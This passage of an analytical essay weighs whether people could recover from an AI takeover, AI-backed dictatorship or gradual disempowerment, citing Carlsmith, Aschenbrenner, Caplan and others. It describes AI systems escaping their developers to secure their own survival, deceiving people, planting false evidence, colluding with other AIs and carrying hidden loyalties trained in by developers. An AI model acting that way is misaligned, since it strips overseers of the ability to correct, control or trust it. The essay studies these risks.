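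In the second half of the exercise, set a week later, the participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread worldwide and begun taking over factories. They didn't communicate, and their goals were unknown. All four groups wanted to counterattack but weren't sure how, and many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then. They found some measures that made sense whoever the attacker was, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

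The pessimism partly reflects the scenario, in which the agents had spread across the world before anyone identified them. Four discussions of about two hours each also can't show how likely a real response is to succeed. But the difficulty of identifying the attacker doesn't depend on those details, and an AI could make it worse by planting evidence against China. Even without planted evidence, a week of confusion could be very harmful if the attacker was software that could copy itself in minutes.

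### Would other AI systems help?

Many people who think humans would regain control expect a misaligned AI to face other AI systems as well as people. In his report, Carlsmith estimated a 40% chance that costly power-seeking by AI would grow into permanent disempowerment. Eleven reviewers' estimates of the same probability ranged from well under 1% to 95%, with a median of 50%.

Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, puts the chance of disempowerment at about 20%, counting mainly cases that would be catastrophic. He argues that society already contains powerful organisations with bad or selfish goals, and that they keep each other in check. Amazon, for example, is powerful and doesn't share all of humanity's aims, but laws and competitors limit it. He expects a misaligned AI to face similar limits unless one system suddenly becomes far stronger than the others, or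 many systems work together to deceive people for years.

Carlsmith replies that people also compete with one another and no one person rules the world, but chimpanzees are still powerless. He imagines a world of very capable AI systems, each trying to get as many clicks as possible for a different website. They might be too evenly matched for any to defeat the rest, while people were too weak to influence any of them. So competition among AI systems would protect people's control only if people, with the AI they could direct, were strong enough to compete too.

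Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, consider a stable conflict between misaligned AI systems as one way humanity might survive. They doubt it would last, because each new capability could upset the balance. They consider a span of thousands of years, and even a 0.1% chance of disastrous failure each year would add up to about 63% over each thousand years.

They also count people as surviving if AI systems hold political control but leave them much freedom in their personal lives. A stand-off between AI systems could therefore let people survive without regaining control.

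Aschenbrenner expects some AI systems to fight on the human side. Narrow systems could defend computers against hacking, and he thinks it would be fairly easy to tell one AI to fight another. The American and Chinese militaries would each have strong reasons to make sure their AI systems resisted the other side's. He argues that people would lose everything only if all these systems failed in much the same way and then worked together.

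Carlsmith thinks other AIs could easily be misaligned too, because if nobody knew how to align advanced AI, everyone who built it would build misaligned systems. Those systems could leave people powerless without cooperating. He also points out that people who wanted a misaligned AI to win a fight would have reason to give it more resources and independence, much the same problem as with Vermeer's hunter program. But if AI develops gradually, he expects complicated bargaining between people and several moderately powerful systems rather than a single AI bloc united against humanity, and he finds that somewhat reassuring. One AI might expose another's deception if people could offer it the right reward, though he regards this as a temporary fix at best.

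Aschenbrenner also suggests controlling computing power by force. If a misaligned AI started causing havoc, the US Navy could stop shipments of chips, and missiles could destroy its data centres. Carlsmith agrees that the need for computing power would help people track the largest systems and respond to them. But running an AI takes much less computing power than training it, so a misaligned AI might need only a small share of the world's supply to be dangerous. It could buy that share, steal it or persuade someone to provide it. Governments might also be unsure that anything was wrong, or unwilling to accept the consequences of attacking a data centre in another country.

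Another reviewer, the philosopher David Thorstad, put the chance of disempowerment at this step at only 0.5%. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) now argues that the case for power-seeking AI rests on a strong version of the claim that power is useful for almost any goal, and that none of the leading defences establishes that strong version. If he's right, a takeover is less likely to begin, but his argument wouldn't be reassuring once an AI had seized control, since its goals would evidently have led it to seek power.

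### Would early failures be enough warning?

A weak AI would be much easier to correct than a strong one, so an early failed attempt to seize power could be useful. Aschenbrenner imagines such an attempt frightening governments into halting work on these systems while researchers use narrower AI to solve alignment. He thinks societies are already too cautious about new technology. During the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, regulators paused a vaccine because of extremely rare side effects.

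Carlsmith doubts that the world would agree to stop developing such a profitable technology. The AI would have to be dangerous enough to prompt a worldwide halt but too weak to take control, and there may be few such systems. He also notes that people aren't always cautious, since some researchers make viruses more dangerous in order to study them.

Cappelen and colleagues expect an accident to lead to a ban only if it is serious, clearly caused by AI and hard to blame on a fault that developers could easily fix. The Hindenburg disaster ended passenger airship travel, but cars kill over a million people a year, and no country has banned them. No accident has held back a technology for anything like a thousand years.

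The Hugging Face breach was an early warning, but it didn't stop companies from developing stronger AI. Successful defences may make a ban less likely. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety system that prevents an AI from destroying a city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody stops AI development, and a stronger system gets past the same defences in 2040 and destroys humanity. They suggest planning how to use accidents to win support for a ban, though they don't conclude that people should let accidents happen.

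Warnings are also most useful before a takeover or early in one. People who had already lost control of their armies and power stations could learn a great deal from an AI's mistakes and still be unable to act on what they learned.

### Would the AI be afraid to improve itself?

People could have more time to respond if a misaligned AI were unsure that a successor would share its goals. *Non technical strategies for confronting a human level AI* describes a system that considers building a successor too risky, and instead escapes from its developers and tries to secure its own survival. People would then face an opponent of roughly human ability for some time before it became much stronger.

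Cappelen and colleagues discuss a similar argument by Peter Salib, who thinks AI systems won't want to improve themselves. Such systems might persuade people to ban further AI research. The AI in the escape scenario would also have reason to oppose the development of stronger systems that didn't share its goals, so people and the AI might both want a ban.

But an AI can gain power without building a successor. It could make more copies of itself, get better hardware or find ways to run on less computing power. If its rivals kept improving, it might decide that building an unreliable successor was less dangerous than falling behind. It might also solve the alignment problem, perhaps by studying its own workings and running thousands of copies to help. An AI's reluctance to build a successor would therefore give people valuable but limited time. In their reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues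 doubt that people could deter AI systems vastly more powerful than themselves. If they are right, people would need to use that time before AI became too powerful to deter.

### What the end of empires suggests

History seems more hopeful, because many conquered and colonised peoples regained their independence, sometimes after centuries. Only some of the reasons they succeeded would apply to people living under AI.

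Some conquered or enslaved peoples regained control partly because their rulers needed them. The enslaved workers of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, produced much of the world's sugar and coffee, so their revolt in 1791 threatened one of France's main sources of wealth. Britain governed India largely through Indian soldiers, police and clerks. When sailors of the Royal Indian Navy mutinied in 1946, British officials had good reason to worry about the rest of the armed forces. In much of North America and Australia, settlers wanted Indigenous people's land more than their labour, and Indigenous peoples there have not regained control of most of their land. A partial AI takeover would resemble British India because the AI would still need people's work. After a complete takeover, people would be closer to the position of Indigenous Australians, because the AI might want the land and energy they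 used but not their work.

Wars between rulers have also given the people they ruled a chance at independence. Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided up all of Poland by 1795, and Poland became independent again in 1918, after the First World War had brought down those empires. Japan drove the Dutch out of Indonesia in 1942, and Indonesian leaders declared independence when Japan surrendered three years later. Wars between AI systems could give people a similar chance, especially if one side needed human allies. But the Poles and Indonesians could run their own countries once their rulers had gone. People who no longer knew how to run a power station might pass from one AI ruler to another, or die in the fighting.

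Empires also relied on soldiers who could tire of fighting. In 1974, Portuguese officers tired of wars in Africa overthrew their own government, and Portugal's African colonies were independent by the end of the following year. An AI's robots wouldn't grow tired or homesick. The Portuguese could also go home, whereas an AI that controlled the Earth would have nowhere to withdraw to unless it had expanded into space.

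Finally, moral views changed. In 1960, the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration calling for an end to colonialism. No country voted against it, though Britain, France and Portugal were among those that abstained. Colonised people had helped to bring about this change by appealing to ideals of freedom and equality that many of their rulers claimed to share. This could happen again only if the AI cared about something that people could appeal to.

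Aschenbrenner thinks AI training might produce a sophisticated morality, since evolution did so despite being a crude process. Carlsmith doubts that a system trained to get clicks would end up with anything like human morality, however intelligent it became. He doesn't expect greater understanding to lead every mind to the same values. An AI that protected its goals in the ways *AGI and Lock-in* describes might never give up the goal of ruling people. If its goals did drift, it could become more willing to free people, but it could just as easily come to treat them worse.

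## Could AI make a dictatorship permanent?

A misaligned AI in full control might need nobody, but every human dictator so far has needed soldiers to fight for him, officials to carry out his orders and eventually an heir. Many dictatorships have ended because these people turned on the ruler or changed course after he died. If AI could do their jobs, a dictatorship might last much longer.

### Why past regimes fell

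*AGI and Lock-in* discusses four reasons why governments have failed to last: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, technical and social changes that favour new values, and rebellion. These reasons overlap, and there may be others. AI would affect each differently.

Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years before Germany lost the Second World War. The Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish conquerors and their local allies destroyed it. Outsiders can also force change without invading. Japan had almost given up guns during its long isolation, but rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. AI alone wouldn't remove the danger from other states, because they could build AI too. That danger would disappear only if one state got so far ahead that no other could threaten it, or if the whole world came under one government.

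Automated research could give one state such a lead, as Karnofsky suggested. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years, so a one-year lead would equal more than a decade of progress at today's pace. The paper lists "human takeover", by whoever controls superintelligence, as a separate danger from takeover by AI.

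New technology has often changed what people value and who holds power. Farming brought large groups of people together, which favoured hierarchy over equality. The printing press helped Protestantism spread. AI would probably strengthen this effect at first by speeding up technological change. If wars and shifts of power sped up as well, leaders who only wanted to stay safe and in office for the rest of their lives might have to make society far more stable than they otherwise would. The effect would fade once people or AI had invented every major technology. It might fade sooner for a group that already dominated the world, because a single invention would be unlikely to help a weak faction overtake it.

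*AGI and Lock-in* divides successful rebellions into those that win because the regime's own supporters launch or allow them, and those that win even though its supporters fight back.

| Cause of collapse | Example | Likely effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Nazi Germany, 1945 | Little effect while rivals have comparable AI; removes the cause if one state dominates the world |
| Ageing and succession | The Soviet Union after Stalin | Weakens it, and could remove it if rulers stopped ageing or AI succeeded them |
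| Technical and social change | Printing and the Reformation | Strengthens it at first, then may remove it |
| Rebellion that supporters join or allow | Romania, 1989 | Removes it if loyal AI replaces those supporters |
| Rebellion that supporters resist | China's Nationalist government, 1949 | Weakens it as the gap in military power grows |

### The problem of succession

The economist Bryan Caplan's 2008 chapter *The totalitarian threat* examines how long the most extreme dictatorships could last. The main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century were short-lived, and Caplan asked whether that was inevitable or just lucky. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died in 1953. After Mao died in 1976, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume fairly normal lives and began moving towards a market economy. In both countries, new leaders chose to loosen control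 without the regime being overthrown.

In parts of the chapter published on Econlib (2005), Caplan explained why successors tend to do this. A totalitarian state alongside freer ones has to learn from them or fall dangerously behind. But its future leaders then see that people elsewhere are richer and happier, and may stop believing in their own system. An heir who grew up knowing nothing of the outside world would be more faithful but less able to compete. Caplan therefore thought the greatest technological danger was anything that solved the problem of succession, and the greatest political danger was movement towards world government, which would leave no freer states to learn from or envy.

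Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism*, part of a book club on George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, includes a reader's summary of his view that such regimes could last much longer, perhaps indefinitely, if successors were as ruthless as the founders. On this account, Soviet communism collapsed because the rulers after Stalin gradually lost their nerve.

North Korea only partly fits this account. The Kim family has ruled since 1948 and twice passed power from father to son without giving up much control, which supports the idea that a ruthless line of successors can last. But it has ruled next to a much richer and freer country, and Kim Jong Un reportedly went to school in Switzerland, so seeing how others live doesn't always demoralise an heir.

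AI could help dictatorships with succession in several ways. It might speed up medical research enough to stop rulers from ageing. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by a careers advice organisation, warns that better lie detection could help a regime exclude anyone who isn't a true believer. Clare (2024), who wrote a later version of the profile, adds that a regime could encode its ideology and aims in an AI system that outlives its founders. Such a system would need the resets and checks that *AGI and Lock-in* proposes for keeping an AI's goals steady, but it wouldn't be swayed by Western prosperity as a human successor might be.

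### Would an ageless dictator rule for ever?

Stalin had a programme of research into extending his own life. Caplan told the 80,000 Hours podcast that if it had succeeded, there was an 80% chance that Stalin would still be ruling Russia. Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford University, disagreed on a later episode. He had used databases of political leaders to estimate how the risk of losing power changed with age for the most authoritarian ones. He found that if they didn't age, they would stay in power only about four years longer than their current average of about 12.

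A dictator's risk of losing power is high at first, because he still has many enemies. It falls as he gets rid of them, then slowly rises again, partly because he is getting old. But Sandberg found that relatively few dictators die of natural causes. Most lose power to people around them who want the job and eventually tire of waiting, and a dictator who didn't age would still face that threat.

A rough calculation shows why AI could change this result. Suppose a dictator faced the same risk of losing power every year. An average rule of 12 years would mean an annual risk of 1/12, or about 8.3%. Without ageing, the average would be 16 years and the risk 1/16, or about 6.3%. Ageing would therefore account for about 2 percentage points of the risk, and everything else for about 6. If AI removed everything else and left only ageing, the average would rise to

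1 ÷ (1/12 − 1/16) = 48 years.

If AI removed both causes, nothing in the calculation would end the dictator's rule. The 48-year figure is too high for a man who takes power at 55, because the real risk from ageing rises steeply in old age. But removing one cause of a dictator's downfall does little to prolong his rule while the others remain, and each cause matters more as the others disappear.

Sandberg's average also has limited relevance to dictators like Stalin and Mao, who died in office and so were among the minority whose rule ended with old age or illness. And a few exceptionally secure rulers could affect the average more than all the rest. If only 2% of ageless dictators held power for a thousand years, they alone would raise the average by almost 20 years, far more than the four years in Sandberg's estimate. His data can't rule out such rulers, because nobody in it could have lived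 that long.

Nyrup, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, reports that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. Medicine may be keeping dictators alive for longer, or they may have found better ways to stay in power. If the second reason matters more, dictators were already becoming harder to remove before they had much help from AI.

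### Soldiers who can refuse

A dictator needs many other people to arrest crowds, collect taxes and run railways, and his power often collapses when enough of them refuse. In Leipzig on 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched against the East German government, and the police and soldiers waiting for them didn't attack. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev, but elite troops wouldn't storm the Russian parliament, and the coup failed within three days.

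One commander's refusal to obey is rarely enough to bring down a dictatorship. In 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The Chinese government imprisoned him, found other commanders who would obey, and stayed in power.

The economist Ludwig von Mises thought dictators had to follow public opinion because otherwise the people would overthrow them. *Mises' democracy–dictatorship equivalence theorem* (Caplan, 2007) argues that Mises greatly overestimated how much revolution disciplines dictators. If Caplan is right, a dictator's own supporters are the more serious threat, as Sandberg's work also suggests. A regime can survive being hated by millions, but it needs soldiers, police and officials to carry out its orders.

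AI could replace these people. Robots and drones could do the work of soldiers, and AI systems could read the reports that secret policemen read now, assess taxes and run ministries. Workers would lose their influence too. In 1980, strikes forced Poland's communist government to recognise Solidarity, an independent trade union, because the country needed its shipyards and factories. A government whose factories ran without people could ignore a strike. As long as some of the work still needed people, they would keep some power to refuse, as they would in a partial takeover by a misaligned AI.

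Replacing soldiers with AI would also change how a regime could fail. A human army is made up of different people, so its loyalty can wear away as some units desert and others hesitate. An army of copies of the same AI system would tend to act alike. If the system was loyal, a crowd could not split the army by pleading with it. But a single flaw or hidden instruction could turn the whole army against the ruler at once.

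A dictatorship with loyal AI might not need to be as brutal as those of the past. Caplan writes that totalitarian governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, and that only a small part of their brutality was necessary to keep them in power. He argues that the main purpose of the brutality was to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants. A ruler with AI servants wouldn't need willing human ones, so his regime might be much more comfortable to live under than Stalin's and still much harder to remove.

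### How a small group might take power

*AI-enabled coups*, by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), explains how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. Past coups needed the cooperation of at least part of the army and the acceptance of many other people. A group that could replace these people with AI would need far fewer allies.

*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (Wiblin, 2025) describes three ways this could happen. Someone could turn a country's existing armed forces against its government, which would be easier if those forces already relied on AI. A private group could build its own army of AI-controlled machines. Or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the courts, elections and other limits on his power, with no single moment when the old system ended.

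Much would depend on whom the AI systems obeyed. A head of government might openly insist that military AI follow his orders, even unlawful ones. Developers could also secretly train a system to serve them, then sell it to the army and the civil service. The buyers might not find out until the system acted on its hidden loyalty, and by then the developers would have a system loyal to them in every office that used it. The risk would be greatest if AI was improving quickly and only a few people had access to the best systems, because nobody else could check those systems or resist the people using them.

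A dictatorship that began this way could be more secure from the start than those in Sandberg's data. An ordinary dictator faces the most danger soon after taking power, because he owes his position to people who could take it away. A ruler who took power with loyal AI would depend much less on such people.

But the dictator might not be able to trust the AI either. In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, a commenter argued that anyone who used AI to seize power would also make it very easy for misaligned AI to seize power. The plotters would have to give the AI the means to overthrow a government, and they couldn't easily use other people to keep it in check, since the plan was to do without them. If the AI was misaligned, the coup could end in an AI takeover that left everyone without power, including the would-be dictator.

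### Evidence from China

No government has yet replaced its army and officials with AI, so the evidence so far concerns the much narrower question of whether AI helps an existing autocracy control protest. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied police use of facial recognition in China. It compared 9,267 protests, demands and threats that the news media had reported between 2014 and 2020 with records of almost three million government purchases, including 28,023 public security contracts with firms that made facial-recognition AI. One of these contracts, from Heilongjiang province in 2018, was for a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

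Local police bought more facial recognition after unrest. A rise of one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) in a prefecture's unrest led to about 0.2 standard deviations more buying in the next quarter. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest, which suggests that the police were responding to it rather than buying more anyway.

Something else, such as a change in the local economy, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. Beraja and colleagues therefore also ran an analysis using only the unrest they could predict from the local weather combined with whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. A thunderstorm can affect whether people protest, but it gives the police no other obvious reason to buy facial recognition. The effect on purchases was larger in this analysis, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

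The study used the weather again to test whether the technology worked. Weather that tends to increase unrest led to less of it in prefectures whose police had already built up more facial-recognition AI. AI purchases by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference. The police systems themselves therefore probably reduced unrest, and the result doesn't just reflect calmer places being able to afford AI.

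The police forces that bought more AI later hired fewer new staff, and a larger share of their new hires were in skilled desk jobs. This is a small example of AI replacing the people a government relies on to keep order. But the police still needed desk staff, who could in principle refuse to pass on what the cameras found.

The purchases also helped the industry. Within two years of winning its first contract from police in an area with recent unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%, including some for commercial customers. The firms also became three times as likely to start exporting, so other governments can now buy technology that Chinese police contracts helped fund.

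This is good evidence that AI can help an autocracy suppress local protest, but much weaker evidence that it can keep one in power. Most of the unrest was far too small to threaten the government, and the study doesn't cover plots within the elite, which have brought down more dictators than popular unrest has. The study also relies on news reports, so it would overstate the effect if police with better technology were also better at keeping protests out of the news. Beraja and colleagues found similar levels of unrest in other sources, including Radio Free Asia. They don't claim that China's stability is mainly due to AI. The data end in 2020, before AI systems could read and summarise a whole population's messages.

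### What could still bring such a regime down

Dictators are often badly informed because people are afraid to tell them the truth. In December 1989, the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu called a mass rally in Bucharest to show how much support he had. The crowd jeered him, the army changed sides the next day, and he fled. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials reported enormous harvests that didn't exist. The state took grain based on those figures, and tens of millions of people starved. Mao's regime survived, so even a terrible mistake doesn't always end a dictatorship.

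AI surveillance could give a ruler better information than subordinates who are afraid to report bad news. But people who know they are being watched learn to hide what they think, and an AI trained on their behaviour might mistake obedience for support. A government that used AI to stop every protest before it started could also lose a source of information. Beraja and colleagues mention an argument that reports of local unrest help China's central government discover what local officials are concealing. And an AI adviser could mislead a ruler to further its own goals, as some of today's models have misled their users in tests.

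Economic weakness has undermined other dictatorships. Entrepreneurs have less reason to invent things if the ruler can take their companies, and the Soviet Union fell far behind the West in most civilian technology. AI would probably reduce this weakness, because AI systems doing research wouldn't work less hard for fear of losing property. The Chinese evidence also suggests that spending on repression can fund innovation instead of preventing it, at least in technology that the police want to buy. A dictatorship could still make disastrous investments if nobody dared to criticise its plans. But poverty has been most dangerous to dictators when their subjects could compare themselves with richer neighbours, or when the state could no longer afford to match its rivals' armies.

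Splits within the elite would be harder to eliminate than protest. Lavrentiy Beria, who controlled the Soviet security police, was one of the most feared men in the country when Stalin died. Less than four months later, his colleagues arrested him with the help of army officers, and they had him shot. A dictatorship run by AI would also have an elite, the people who trained the systems, maintained them or had the authority to change their instructions. This group might be very small and easy to watch, but any one of its members could be more dangerous than a general is today.

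The ruler could try to do without an elite by making the AI obey him alone. He would then have to decide what it should do if he became ill, went missing or gave an order that seemed insane. If the AI could overrule him in such cases, he wouldn't be fully in charge. If it couldn't, anyone who impersonated or blackmailed him would control the state. Sharing the authority with several people would solve this but bring back the rivals he wanted to get rid of.

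Opponents of the regime would have technology too. Ord, whom 80,000 Hours quotes in its older profile, points out that the internet and encrypted messages have helped people organise against their rulers. He thinks the balance could stay even or shift towards freedom, but sees a credible chance that it will shift towards control. Much would depend on whether ordinary people could still use powerful AI of their own. A regime that controlled the large data centres could give its supporters far better tools than its opponents had.

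### Lasting for decades and lasting for ever

Even if these weaknesses are small, they matter over a long enough time. A regime with a 1.4% chance of collapsing each year has about an even chance of lasting 50 years. To have the same chance of lasting a thousand years, it must reduce the annual risk to about 0.07%, or 1 in 1,400. For a million years, the risk must be about 1 in 1.4 million. Better surveillance and loyal guards might be enough for 50 years. Lasting a million years would require protection against almost everything that could go wrong, including dangers nobody foresaw when the regime began.

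However, a regime doesn't need that much security at first, since *AGI and Lock-in* suggests it could become more stable gradually. And if a society has some fixed chance each year of entering a state it can't leave, it will almost certainly enter one eventually, even if many dictatorships collapse first.

A dictatorship that eventually ended could still be an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition. It would be one if it lasted until an asteroid or some other outside force destroyed humanity. A dictatorship that lasted 300 years and left behind a healthy population able to rebuild its institutions would instead be what he calls a dark age.

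Whether the regime has outside rivals affects nearly all of the causes of collapse. Under a single world government, no foreign power could invade, shelter exiles or arm rebels, and no freer country could make an heir doubt the system. The government could also slow down new technology if it found the changes threatening, without falling behind a rival. The main remaining danger would be trouble within the regime, which is the danger loyal AI could do the most to reduce.

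The rivals would have to be freer than the regime to have all these effects. In *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, three totalitarian superstates fight a war that none of them can win, and Orwell writes that they prop one another up "like three sheaves of corn". Caplan, discussing the book on Econlib, argues that such regimes stay in power by making people fear vicious foreign enemies. One reader of his earlier excerpts pointed out that a world government would have no foreign enemy to blame. That might weaken a dictatorship that relied on frightened people, but AI soldiers wouldn't need an enemy to keep them loyal. Three AI-run dictatorships could find it harder to stay unchanged than Orwell's superstates did, because any of them that stopped improving its AI might lose to the others.

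A government might be left without rivals through conquest, a decisive lead in AI, or an agreement between countries. Caplan was especially worried about an agreement. He argued that exaggerated fears of other disasters could persuade countries to unite under one government, which could then become totalitarian. 80,000 Hours accepts the danger but thinks some increase in global cooperation is probably worth the risk, since countries need to work together to prevent engineered pandemics and other catastrophes. It isn't sure how to weigh the chance that surveillance would stop a terrorist from making a biological weapon against the help it would give a future dictator.

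### How likely is it?

On Econlib in 2008, Caplan quoted his chapter's estimate of a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. He admitted that this involved a lot of guesswork and said he had never lost a night's sleep over it. The older 80,000 Hours profile put the risk of perpetual totalitarianism much lower, because most long-lasting regimes would still end at some point.

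The later version at 80,000 Hours put the chance below 1%. In a simplified calculation, Clare gave a 10% chance that someone would invent an AI system that gave its owner a decisive advantage over all rivals. He gave a 3% chance that a totalitarian state would have it first, or that the first state to have it would become totalitarian, and a 1% chance that this state could then use AI to stay in power perpetually. Multiplying these gives

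0.10 × 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.00003,

or about 1 in 33,000. Some readers thought this was far too low.

Caplan's figure is over 1,600 times higher, partly because he and Clare were estimating different things. A regime that lasted for two thousand years would count for Caplan but not for Clare. The rest of the gap depends heavily on Clare's last two numbers, which are also the ones most affected by the arguments about AI. If a small group could use AI to take over a democracy, 3% might be too low for the second step. If *AGI and Lock-in* is right that a dominant institution could probably keep its goals and its power for millions of years, 1% looks very low for the third. Raising them to 10% and 50%, for illustration, would bring the total to 0.5%, even with no change in the chance of a decisive lead in AI.

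## Could people lose control for good without anyone seizing it?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people might give power away, without a dictator or a misaligned AI taking it, through many separate decisions to let AI do some job better or more cheaply. Nobody would have to want the result, and every AI system could do exactly what its owner asked. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes such dangers as systemic because they come from how AI fits into society and don't require any single system to behave badly.

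### Institutions that need people

Economies, cultures and states often harm people, but they have always needed them. Kulveit and colleagues think this need has protected people in ways that nobody designed. People have explicit means of control, such as voting and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because companies need staff to turn up and governments need citizens to earn taxable income. AI that replaced human work and thinking could weaken both the explicit control and this influence.

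Companies mostly make what people will pay for, and most people pay with wages. In an economy that produces 100 a year, people might receive and spend 80 while companies reinvest 20. If AI made that economy ten times larger but people's incomes only doubled, to 160, people would be twice as rich, but their share of spending would fall from 80% to 16%. Most of the economy would then supply companies with chips, robots and power stations. People might still own those companies, but a company that paid generous dividends would grow more slowly than one that reinvested everything, so the companies whose owners asked for the least would come to dominate.

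So far, culture has depended on people to spread it. A sect that killed all its followers would have nobody left to spread its beliefs, and people soon forget songs they don't enjoy. If AI systems wrote most of the news, music and political arguments, and chose which ones to pass on, ideas could spread widely even if they did people no good.

States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A dictator might replace them with AI to avoid depending on them. An elected government could do the same without meaning to, by buying better equipment and trying to save money.

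### From tax revenue to representation

English kings who needed money for wars had to call parliaments, which granted taxes in return for concessions. An example with invented numbers shows how AI could undo this kind of bargain.

Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages and on what workers buy, and 20% from taxes on company profits. A general strike that halved wages and workers' spending would cost it 40% of its revenue while it lasted. If AI then takes over most jobs, most of the revenue from wages disappears, and parliament raises taxes on AI companies to pay for pensions and a basic income. The policy is sensible and probably popular. But the government now gets 90% of its revenue from AI companies, and a strike that halved the rest would cost it only 5%.

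The government's other incentives change too. An extra year of schooling that costs $10,000 might once have brought in $15,000 in later taxes. If graduates no longer earn wages, it brings in almost nothing, and ministers may want to cut spending on schools. A company that pays a tenth of the government's revenue can threaten to move its data centres abroad, and might use that threat to get looser rules on automation. Those rules would make the government depend on AI companies even more.

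Citizens could lose control even while they kept voting. Governments respect election results partly because a government that ignored them would face strikes, unpaid taxes and soldiers who might refuse orders. If AI made all of these harmless to the government, only law, habit and the consciences of those in office would lead it to respect an election.

States that rely on oil revenue give a rough idea of what might happen. Saudi Arabia doesn't tax its citizens' wages and has no elected national parliament. Norway also earns a great deal from oil, but it was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969 and is still one of the most democratic countries. So the source of a government's money doesn't alone determine how it treats its citizens, especially if they already have strong institutions. But Norway still needs its people for almost everything else, including running the oil platforms,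 so its example doesn't show how a state would behave if it didn't need them at all.

### How one loss leads to another

People with little influence in one part of society usually turn to another part for help. Workers who can't bargain with their employer ask parliament for better laws, and citizens whom politicians ignore go to the press. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI could weaken people in all these places at once, because power in one spreads to the others. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* recounts their analogy to the tobacco industry, whose money gave it influence over politics and culture as well as its own market.

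In the example, AI companies could spend some of their profits on lobbying and on AI systems that write the news. Voters who got their information from those systems might support more automation. Parliament would then have less reason to protect the remaining workers. As those workers lost income, they would find it harder to fund their own newspapers, unions or parties. By the time people wanted to reverse the trend, they might have lost influence over the institutions they needed to do it.

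### What would stop people from taking control back?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people's loss of control could become effectively irreversible. This is harder to show than the loss itself, because nobody in their scenario is planning to keep people out of power and something else would have to block recovery.

Competition is the most obvious obstacle to taking back control. Suppose one country decides that people must again approve every important decision in its companies and ministries. If its economy then grows by 5% a year while its rivals' economies grow by 10%, after 20 years it will be 39% as large relative to theirs as it was at the start. A company that put human managers back in charge could lose its customers much faster. If every country made the change together, none would fall behind, but each would be tempted to cheat.

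People might also no longer know how to take over. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. The more a system can do by itself, the less practice its human operators get, which leaves them less prepared to step in when they are needed. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this now applies to AI agents, which carry out long series of steps with little supervision. Users who have to approve one action after another stop paying close attention. Experienced programmers treat an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Beginners may never acquire the skills they would need to spot a mistake. Careless approvals could also make later systems worse, because developers use human feedback to train them.

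Lost skills alone probably couldn't keep people out of power forever. An AI that can run a power grid could also help teach people to run one, and a country could train a new generation of engineers in a decade or two. But the country would depend on AI in the meantime, and would have to keep paying for training that its competitors didn't fund.

People would also have less bargaining power, because if nobody needed them, they would have only the rights that others were willing to respect. Companies that profited from the arrangement would have the money and motive to oppose reform.

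| Obstacle to recovery | Does it respond to people's attempts? | Does it grow if people wait? | Would it disappear if everyone agreed to go back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI in power | Yes, deliberately | Probably, as the AI learns and expands | No, because the AI would still resist |
| Competition | Yes, because rivals gain on anyone who slows down | Yes, as AI pulls further ahead of human workers | Mostly |
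| Lost skills | No | Yes, as experienced people retire | No, because training takes years |
| Lost bargaining power | Partly, because companies lobby against reform | Yes, until AI can do everything | Yes, but the companies that profit would have to agree too |

Like an adaptive opponent, competition puts anyone who tries to change course at a disadvantage, whatever method they choose. But it doesn't hide, lie or study a failed reform in order to defeat the next one, so people could plan in the open, keep some engineers in practice and try the same idea again ten years later. Reformers would still face some real opponents, such as lobbyists, who do learn from past campaigns. Those opponents wouldn't all want the same things, however, and reformers could make deals with some of them.

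Even without an adversary, people could lose much of their chance of regaining control by waiting. Suppose, for illustration, that a serious attempt this decade has a 40% chance of success, and that growing dependence on AI halves that chance every ten years. If people try now and once a decade after that, they have about a 61% chance of ever succeeding. If they wait 20 years to start, they have only a 19% chance. A failed attempt would lose them only time, whereas an adversary would also learn from each failure.

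But dependence can't keep growing without limit. Once AI did all the work, the chance of regaining control might settle at some low level, and people who kept trying would then almost certainly succeed eventually, even if it took centuries. For the loss to be permanent, people would have to give up, or something worse would have to happen first. A misaligned AI or a dictator might seize control of a society that could no longer resist, or people's values might change until they no longer wanted control. People might also die out. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a version of the scenario in which people lose their jobs to AI and can't afford what they need to survive. Gradual disempowerment is therefore more convincing as a route to permanent disempowerment than as a condition that would last forever by itself.

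### Evidence from conversations with Claude

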